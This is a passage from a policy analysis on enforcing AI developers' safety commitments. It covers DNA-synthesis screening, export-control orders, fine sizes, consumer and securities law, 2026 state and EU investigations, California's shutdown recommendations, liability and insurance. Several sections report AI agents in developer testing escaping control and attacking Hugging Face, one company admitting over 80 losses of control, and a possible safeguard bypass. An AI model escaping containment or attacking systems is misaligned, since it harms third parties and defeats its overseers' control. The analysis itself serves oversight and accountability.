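The United States has tried to close that gap through research funding. A 2024 White House framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen regardless of who the customer is. Suppliers and laboratories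 need to check whether a new framework or statute has since taken effect. The UK published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act.

One AI finding has already tightened these checks. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025 by a team led from Microsoft, reported that AI design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that screening software often missed. The researchers had told the software's makers in confidence beforehand, and by publication several had installed fixes that caught most of the altered versions. No regulator had to order the fixes, because the finding pointed to a particular defect in a product and the people who could repair it wanted to.

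A finding that a general model helps novices is harder to act on because it identifies no single defect. It could still justify checking new customers more strictly, requiring human review for a wider range of orders, or extending screening from federally funded buyers to all buyers. Those measures could be worth adopting before anyone is certain of the danger. Anthropic switched on its stricter protections in 2025 because it could no longer rule out the danger. The same uncertainty was a reason for DNA suppliers to take more care, but no law tied their screening to Anthropic's decision.

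The developer may notice a suspicious conversation and the supplier a suspicious order from the same person. Matching these records would catch people whom neither would report alone, but it would also put students and legitimate researchers under surveillance because of what they had asked a chatbot. It would be safer to send suppliers general warnings, such as the date from which they should apply stricter checks, and to share information about individuals only through existing legal procedures.

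### Who had the trigger, the evidence and the power

| | Infrastructure cybersecurity | Dangerous biology | Export control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could set the trigger | Anthropic, which decided alone in April | Developers for their models; the health and agriculture departments for the list of agents | Commerce, in a private letter |
| Who had the evidence | Anthropic and its partners | Developers and evaluators for the model; DNA suppliers for the orders | Amazon, Anthropic and federal officials |
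| Who could compel action | FERC over utilities and financial supervisors over their firms; none of them over Anthropic | The two departments over laboratories; research funders over grant holders | Commerce over Anthropic |
| How fast | Weeks for advice, often years for a binding standard | At once for an emergency listing, usually much longer | About 90 minutes |

Export control comes closest to having everything a conditional commitment needs, because the authority that could act also had access to the evidence, but it lacked a published trigger. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce for one in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and what criteria would end the restriction.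 They also asked whether Commerce had followed the 2018 Act's consultation and public notice process for identifying emerging technology. Kessler later testified that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that no such review was required.

Mayer Brown suggests a remedy within existing law. Once the government has worked out which technical features concern it, Commerce could publish a temporary control in a category reserved for items not yet on its list. Developers could then check a new model against the control before releasing it. But such a control takes time to write and may be out of date by the next generation of models.

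### Should a finding change sector rules automatically?

The strongest reason to make the link automatic is that regulators otherwise need time to act. After the Mythos announcement, financial authorities took more than five weeks to issue advice that added no new duties. If they had written that advice in advance as a rule to be activated by a specified finding, banks could have begun complying on the first day. Banks could also have prepared earlier, because they would have known what the rule would require.

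Cybersecurity already has a rule of this kind. A 2021 CISA directive required federal civilian agencies to fix any flaw that CISA added to a public list of flaws attackers were known to be using, normally within two weeks for recent flaws. CISA did not have to write a new rule for each flaw. A similar list could shorten repair deadlines for utilities once a public testing body found that a model could exploit a class of flaws cheaply.

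The rule should not depend on a developer's finding alone. Thousands of utilities would have to spend money because of a private company's judgement, which they could neither see nor contest. American courts have long been suspicious of laws that let private parties regulate others. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. A developer that sells security tools might also gain from reporting a danger, while one whose customers would face new costs might avoid testing. Requiring AISI or CAISI to confirm the finding would reduce these problems but add some delay.

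The objection to secrecy is harder to answer. The June executive order calls for a classified process to decide which models count as covered frontier models, and the Commerce letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained it. Officials have a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak or details that would help someone build a weapon, but that reason does not cover the legal basis for an order, the kind of danger it addresses or the conditions for lifting it. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

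Automatic duties would be easiest to defend if they were cheap and easy to reverse. A confirmed cyber finding could require utilities to answer a NERC questionnaire and repair listed flaws sooner. A confirmed biological finding could require DNA suppliers to verify new customers more carefully. Each duty could lapse after 90 days unless the sector regulator renewed it and gave reasons. Affected firms could then challenge the renewal.

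Withdrawing a model from the market is much more drastic, and an official should have to decide each case. The developer should normally see the evidence first and have a chance to reply. In June, Anthropic could have used that chance to show that weaker models produced the same results, and the government could have tested the claim before hundreds of millions of people lost access. But if Amazon had found a bypass that unlocked every kind of attack, waiting for a reply could have left it open all weekend. In an emergency, the order could take effect at once, and someone who is cleared to see the evidence and had no part in the original decision would then hold a hearing within three days.

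## What can enforce the commitment

In the United States, the strongest powers over developers come mainly from laws written for other purposes. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to take two Anthropic models off the market with about 90 minutes' notice. Under California's SB 53, the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the lawsuit could take years and the fine is at most $1 million per violation.

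| Instrument | Who can use it | What they must show | Speed | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine under a state AI law | State attorney general | A breach of the law, such as failing to follow the company's own framework | Months to years | No penalty announced |
| Fine under the EU AI Act | European Commission | An intentional or negligent breach of the Act, or of a Commission request or order | Unknown, as no case has finished | Requests for information only |
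| Consumer-protection action | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general, some local prosecutors | A misleading claim or an unfair practice | Usually years | Florida and California have sued; the FTC is investigating |
| Securities claim | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investors | An important false statement, and often intent or recklessness | Years | No known ruling on a safety framework |
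| Court order | Usually an attorney general | A probable breach, and more harm without the order than with it | Days to months | California is seeking one |
| Emergency shutdown | Commission in the EU; Commerce, indirectly, through export controls | In the EU, that the step is necessary and appropriate; in the US, little in public | Minutes to weeks | Commerce, in June |
| Licence | No American authority, for general models | Nothing; the developer would have to show that it met the standard | At once, by refusal | Not available |
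| Purchasing contract | The customer | A breach of the contract's terms | Days to weeks | No known case |
| Civil liability | People who suffered harm | Fault or a defect, and that it caused the harm | Years | No known ruling on a safety framework |
| Insurance | The insurer | Nothing in court; it sets conditions before it offers cover | At each renewal | Some insurers can now exclude AI |

### How large a fine has to be

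A developer that owes a pause gains something by carrying on. Let G be that gain, F the fine, and p the probability that an authority discovers the breach, proves it and collects. A company that cares only about money will keep its promise if:

p × F > G

Suppose, hypothetically, that the pause would last six weeks and cost $100 million a week, so G is $600 million. If p is one half, the fine has to exceed $1.2 billion. Even one half may be optimistic, because it would require, for example, an 80 percent chance that someone discovers the breach, a 90 percent chance that the authority then sues, and a 70 percent chance that it wins.

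SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, which this company would lose in about an hour and 40 minutes of the pause. New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU's maximum for developers of general models is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The table applies these limits to the example. Its daily counts are hypothetical because no court has decided how many violations a six-week breach contains.

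| Law and assumption | Maximum fine | Expected fine if p is one half |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| California, one violation a day for 42 days | $42 million | $21 million |
| New York, one violation a day for 42 days | $124 million | $62 million |
| EU, company with $20 billion in revenue | $600 million | $300 million |
| EU, company with $60 billion in revenue | $1.8 billion | $900 million |
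| Needed to deter the breach | More than $1.2 billion | More than $600 million |

Only the last EU case is enough, and only if the Commission imposes the maximum fine. A 3 percent fine reaches $1.2 billion only if the company's revenue is at least $40 billion. A fast-growing developer with $2 billion in revenue would risk a $60 million fine, although it might gain as much from an early release as a larger rival would.

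Suppose that, besides California's $1 million fine, exposure would cost the company $400 million in lost customers, $300 million in damages to victims and $250 million in cancelled contracts. The total would be $951 million, and half of that is still less than the $600 million gain. The same penalties would be enough if p rose from 50 to 64 percent, so better verification could deter the company as much as a fine of $250 million. The figure for lost customers is the least certain, because some customers may prefer whichever company releases the better model first.

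Taking away the company's profit from the breach also reduces the fine needed. If the court orders the company to give up the $600 million profit, the fine only has to exceed another $600 million. Delay increases the fine needed. For a company that discounts future costs at 10 percent a year, a fine that arrives after five years would have to be about $1.9 billion to deter as much as a $1.2 billion fine today.

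Raising SB 53's maximum fine a thousandfold would be a mistake on its own, because a company writes the framework that it can be fined for breaking. A larger fine would give its lawyers a stronger reason to remove every testable promise. Large fines work better with standards that the company cannot rewrite.

### Older laws with larger penalties

California's Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General seek up to $2,500 per violation, and judges have some freedom in how they count violations. If a judge counted each user who saw a misleading safety claim as a violation, the maximum penalty for a claim seen by 480,000 users would be $1.2 billion. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one on false advertising, at $1,250 per violation, for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

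The state would still have to show that the claim was likely to mislead people. A developer could answer that few customers read its framework, and that it had warned them there that the framework might change. A company that announces it is dropping a promise, as Anthropic did in February, has not necessarily deceived anyone, though it would have if it never meant to keep the promise. Consumer law is better suited to cases where a company says it is following its framework when it isn't.

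The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it usually cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first deceptive claim. It must first obtain an order, which often lasts 20 years, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook settled FTC charges over its privacy promises in 2011, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated the resulting order. A similar order could require an AI developer to follow its framework and submit to outside assessments, which may be more useful than an early fine.

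Under securities law, investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over an important false statement in the prospectus without proving that it meant to deceive them. If a developer sold $5 billion of shares, and the shares lost 30 percent of their value when investors learned that it had ignored a trigger, claims could reach $1.5 billion. The company could reduce them by showing that the price fell for other reasons. Federal law protects many honest forecasts by listed companies from private lawsuits, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering.

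This risk may help explain why the public learned from Anthropic's prospectus that the company had met its research threshold. No AI law set a deadline for disclosing this. But securities law protects investors, so a company could comply by telling them accurately that it had broken a safety promise and expected to profit. Damages and fines also depend on what investors were told, which may have little to do with the danger. In 2022 Boeing paid the SEC $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX.

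### The enforcement record in 2026

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, before the Hugging Face attack. *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI deceived users about ChatGPT's safety and reliability, and quotes the company's claim that safety is "core to our mission". The case concerns harm to users, including suicides, and has little to do with capability triggers. Florida's attempt to hold Altman personally liable could matter more widely, because shareholders bear a company's fines and the executive who made the decision may lose very little.

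On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General and 14 colleagues, all Republicans, wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. They said the company might have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws, and asked it to preserve eleven categories of records. They also demanded that it not punish whistleblowers, and asked it to stop prompting models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it could do this safely. The letter could not compel OpenAI to stop, but the attorneys general warned that a court might punish the company for destroying evidence.

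The request to stop testing shows the risk of using a general power without a technical adviser. The tests were dangerous because OpenAI had failed to contain them, but they also provide the evidence for its cybersecurity trigger. A developer that stopped testing altogether might release a model without knowing what the model could do. An order to move the tests to a better isolated network would deal with the danger and still let the developer collect the evidence.

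California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a further demand for evidence at the end of September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued seven weeks later. The California Department of Justice says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

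Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major lab has identified. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI has shared information with Bonta's office and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations. If they are true, they suggest that even a state with subpoena power struggles to learn what happened inside a developer, which lowers p for every instrument.

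SB 53 has produced accusations but no announced penalty. The Midas Project followed its February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex with another in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's allegation that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. This allegation would make a simpler first case for the Attorney General, because it is far easier to establish whether a company published a document than what "long-range autonomy" means. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, so neither the Midas Project nor a victim can seek one if that office declines.

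The FTC sent document demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Investigators in a deception case would want marketing material because they can compare it with the incident records. On October 26, the day Anthropic pitched its planned share sale to investors, the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The FTC is still investigating and has not announced charges.

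The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11, a spokesman for the European Commission said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

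Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine, so the requests carry more weight than the August letter from the American states.

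The Commission may still lack authority over these incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, and much of the Act depends on a company having put a model on the EU market. The Commission also has few people for the work, with 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

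### Orders, licences and contracts

A court order can prevent harm that a later fine could only punish, and a judge can issue a temporary order within days. When a public authority in California sues under a law that provides for such orders and shows that it will probably win, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant then has to rebut that presumption.

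California's case against Uber and Lyft gives a realistic timetable for court enforcement. The state sued in May 2020, arguing that the companies had misclassified drivers as contractors, and in August a judge ordered them to comply. An appeals court suspended the order ten days later and upheld it in October. In November, voters approved a measure that changed the law in the companies' favour, and the order never took practical effect. Getting the order took three months, which was fast for a court but would be slow if a model were already dangerous.

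States can also obtain binding promises when a company needs their consent. OpenAI needed its regulators' approval to restructure in 2025 because a nonprofit controlled it and attorneys general supervise charitable assets. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that Bonta secured concessions, including that safety would be a priority. Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed the same plan, described a safety committee with authority to halt a model's release. A state can obtain such promises only when a company needs something from it, and most developers have no nonprofit parent.

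Under a licence, the developer always has to show that it meets the standard before it may operate, so the regulator does not need to prove a breach first. The drawback is that a slow or overcautious regulator can block a safe model without having to justify its decision in court until someone appeals. No American authority licenses general AI models. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives* describes a proposed California ballot measure that would create something close to a licence. A commission would review developers' protection plans, issue or revoke annual certifications, and in limited circumstances delay an expansion of a model's capabilities. It could also issue emergency orders.

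Government buyers can put conditions in a contract without a new law. In a May order, the Governor of California (2026) refers to a March order on how the state buys and adopts AI. An agency could require a developer to follow its framework, report when a model meets a trigger and accept cancellation if it does neither. The agency would also need a tested fallback to make its threat to cancel credible.

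For federal contractors, a false statement about compliance can lead to a claim for three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. Employees who expose the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money recovered. In 2022 Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket-engine maker, paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements. The former employee who brought the case received $2.6 million. An engineer who knew that an AI developer had falsified a safety report to a federal customer could bring a similar case, though the law would cover only promises that mattered to the contract.

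### California's November recommendations

On November 18, California's Government Operations Agency published recommendations for a much stronger system, after consulting four outside experts and the state's emergency office. According to the Governor's summary, they call for standards written by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

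| Recommendation | What the state can do already | What needs a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline standards for all AI companies | Set conditions for its own purchases; publish voluntary standards | Binding standards for private companies |
| Independent testing at every stage | Speed up the designation and registration of auditors | A duty to hire them and give them access |
| Wider incident reporting | Ask for voluntary reports; use subpoenas in investigations | A broader duty to report |
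| Verified shutdown plans and emergency orders | Ask a court for an urgent order; possibly use the governor's emergency powers | A clear power for an agency to order a shutdown, and a duty to have a tested plan |
| Cap on AI that builds its successors | Investigate misleading claims about it | The cap itself |

The governor's emergency powers are the least certain means of enforcement. California's Emergency Services Act lists cyberterrorism among the conditions that can justify a state of emergency, during which the governor has broad police powers. A runaway model is not clearly cyberterrorism, although the listed conditions are only examples. A developer would probably challenge an order to stop a model, and the courts would have to decide during the emergency whether the governor had the power to issue it. This is a good reason to write a specific power into law beforehand.

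A shutdown law also has to define what the company must shut down. Cutting off customers would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them internally. Stopping every copy might require the company to halt training, cut network access and contact partners that host the model. If the company has already published the weights, no order can recall them. The law should also let the agency order only some of these steps, because a hospital may be using the same model for tasks that pose no danger.

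The cap on self-improvement could be easy to avoid. If it applies only when an AI model designs its successor "without human input", a company could stay outside it by having one employee approve each step. A limit on the computing power that AI agents may use for research would be easier to check but would also stop harmless work. Accounts of the proposal already differ. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes one supporter, the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, as saying that it includes a ban, whereas the state's summary describes a power to impose a cap.

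The recommendations reverse some earlier decisions. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that his administration then signed the narrower SB 53, after lawmakers had weakened its safety and liability provisions in response to industry lobbying.

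Newsom leaves office in January. Newsroom America reports that his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, while AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI audits, wants Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers now. The route affects when a law takes effect. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 takes effect on January 1, 2028. An urgent bill can take effect at once but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. A law from a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends.

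### Civil liability and insurance

People who suffer harm can sue a developer for negligence or a defective product. To prove negligence, they must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. Evidence that the developer violated its own safety framework would be useful, because it would show that the developer identified a precaution and then did not take it. The violation would not prove negligence by itself, since a developer can promise more than reasonable care requires. A California law in force since January 2026 bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

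Causation is often harder to prove. If a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, the victim has to show that the model's help mattered and that the developer should have foreseen the misuse. Liability is also limited in practice by what the company can pay. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of liability gives it too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, which conditional commitments mainly address.

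Mandatory insurance can partly correct this. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the company, charge more for weak safeguards and refuse cover after a broken promise. American nuclear operators must buy $500 million of private cover for each site, and after a larger accident every operator contributes to a common pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The pool gives each operator a financial reason to care about the others' safety. In return, the law caps the industry's liability, so the public bears the risk of damage above the cap.

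Insurers lack the accident records they need to price AI risks, so some may decline to cover them. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the company to pay for any harm itself, which might make it more careful, but it also removes the insurer as an inspector and leaves less money for victims.

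### The presumption that SB 813 lost

An early version of SB 813 would have given AI developers some protection from liability if private bodies certified their models. The Attorney General would have approved these bodies for renewable three-year terms, and they would have withdrawn certificates from models that fell short. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified when the harm occurred. The version history on CalMatters shows that lawmakers removed this presumption when they replaced the scheme with a state commission. The enacted law includes neither the presumption nor the commission.

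A victim could still win by proving carelessness, because the presumption was rebuttable. Victims have to prove carelessness in any negligence case, so the formal change may have been smaller than it looked. In practice, the certificate would probably have helped developers get weak cases dismissed, settle others for less and persuade juries. It would not have stopped the state from suing over deception.

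Supporters of such protection can point to what remains of SB 813, under which assessment is voluntary and a developer gains little from it except publicity. If certification cost $20 million and cut a developer's expected damages by $50 million, the developer would volunteer, and the public would get an outside check that no law requires. Clear protection might also encourage smaller companies that cannot afford years of litigation. If the certifier could withdraw the certificate, the developer would have a continuing reason to maintain its safeguards.

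The first objection is that developers would have chosen their certifier from competing private bodies, much as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors, and a lenient certificate would have given the same protection as a strict one. Lawsuits also uncover internal documents, so fewer lawsuits would mean less evidence about what goes wrong. The $50 million that the developer saved would come largely from victims, who had no say in the bargain.

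Medical devices are a useful comparison. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval blocks most state lawsuits over the design of the riskiest devices. The Court noted that the Food and Drug Administration spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application. The Court had earlier refused similar protection to devices cleared through a quicker process, which took about 20 hours. The devices that received the stronger protection had been thoroughly reviewed by a public body that the manufacturer did not choose.

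AI certification might justify a presumption on similar terms. The state would assign the certifier, the protection would cover only the version and dangers the certifier had tested, and a developer that withheld a bad result would lose the protection. The legislature was right to remove a presumption that lacked those conditions. It did not replace it with another incentive, but the mandatory testing recommended in November would make one unnecessary.

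### Which authority should lead

A developer-level authority, such as California's Attorney General or the EU's AI Office, may investigate the same events as a banking or health regulator. Suppose a developer hides that its model has met a trigger, and a bank finds out but keeps using the model without checks. These are separate breaches, so the developer's authority should lead on the concealment and the bank's supervisor on the failure to check. American law already divides responsibility this way to some extent, because the FTC generally has no power over banks.

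Cases are harder when several authorities can act on the same breach. One misleading statement about safety could bring actions from the FTC, a dozen states and European authorities. If six authorities each imposed the $1.2 billion penalty from the earlier example, the company would pay $7.2 billion for a breach worth $600 million. That risk might well lead it to publish nothing that anyone could call misleading.

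European courts allow two authorities to punish the same conduct under certain conditions. Belgium's postal regulator and its competition authority both fined the postal company bpost over its pricing. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the law must make such double proceedings predictable, that the authorities must coordinate and act close together in time, and that the combined penalty must fit the seriousness of the offence. Since 2018 the US Justice Department's policy has been to coordinate with other enforcers to avoid needless duplication, but the policy does not bind the states. A simple rule would have each authority deduct what the company has already paid for the same breach and harm.

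Too little enforcement may be a more likely problem than too much. If two authorities each had an independent 30 percent chance of acting, the chance that at least one acted would be 51 percent. If the second acted only when the first did, that chance would be 30 percent, and if each waited for the other, it would be zero. An authority has reason to wait because a complex case against a rich company can use up a small office's budget and still fail.

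A written agreement between authorities could prevent this. The authority that supervises the company that made the disputed decision would lead, and would have 30 days to open a case or explain in writing why not. After that, the other authority could proceed. In an emergency, either could use its own powers at once and hand the case over later. New York could try this most easily, because its Department of Financial Services will both supervise the banks and hold the developers' reports. The department's AI office would still need to involve outside health and energy regulators.

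The lead authority also has to share what it finds with other regulators. The EU's AI Act has a rule that could serve as a template. If a national regulator cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the general-purpose model inside, it can request that information from the AI Office. The office then has 30 days to provide what it considers relevant. A hospital regulator in Ohio has no equivalent right to request information.
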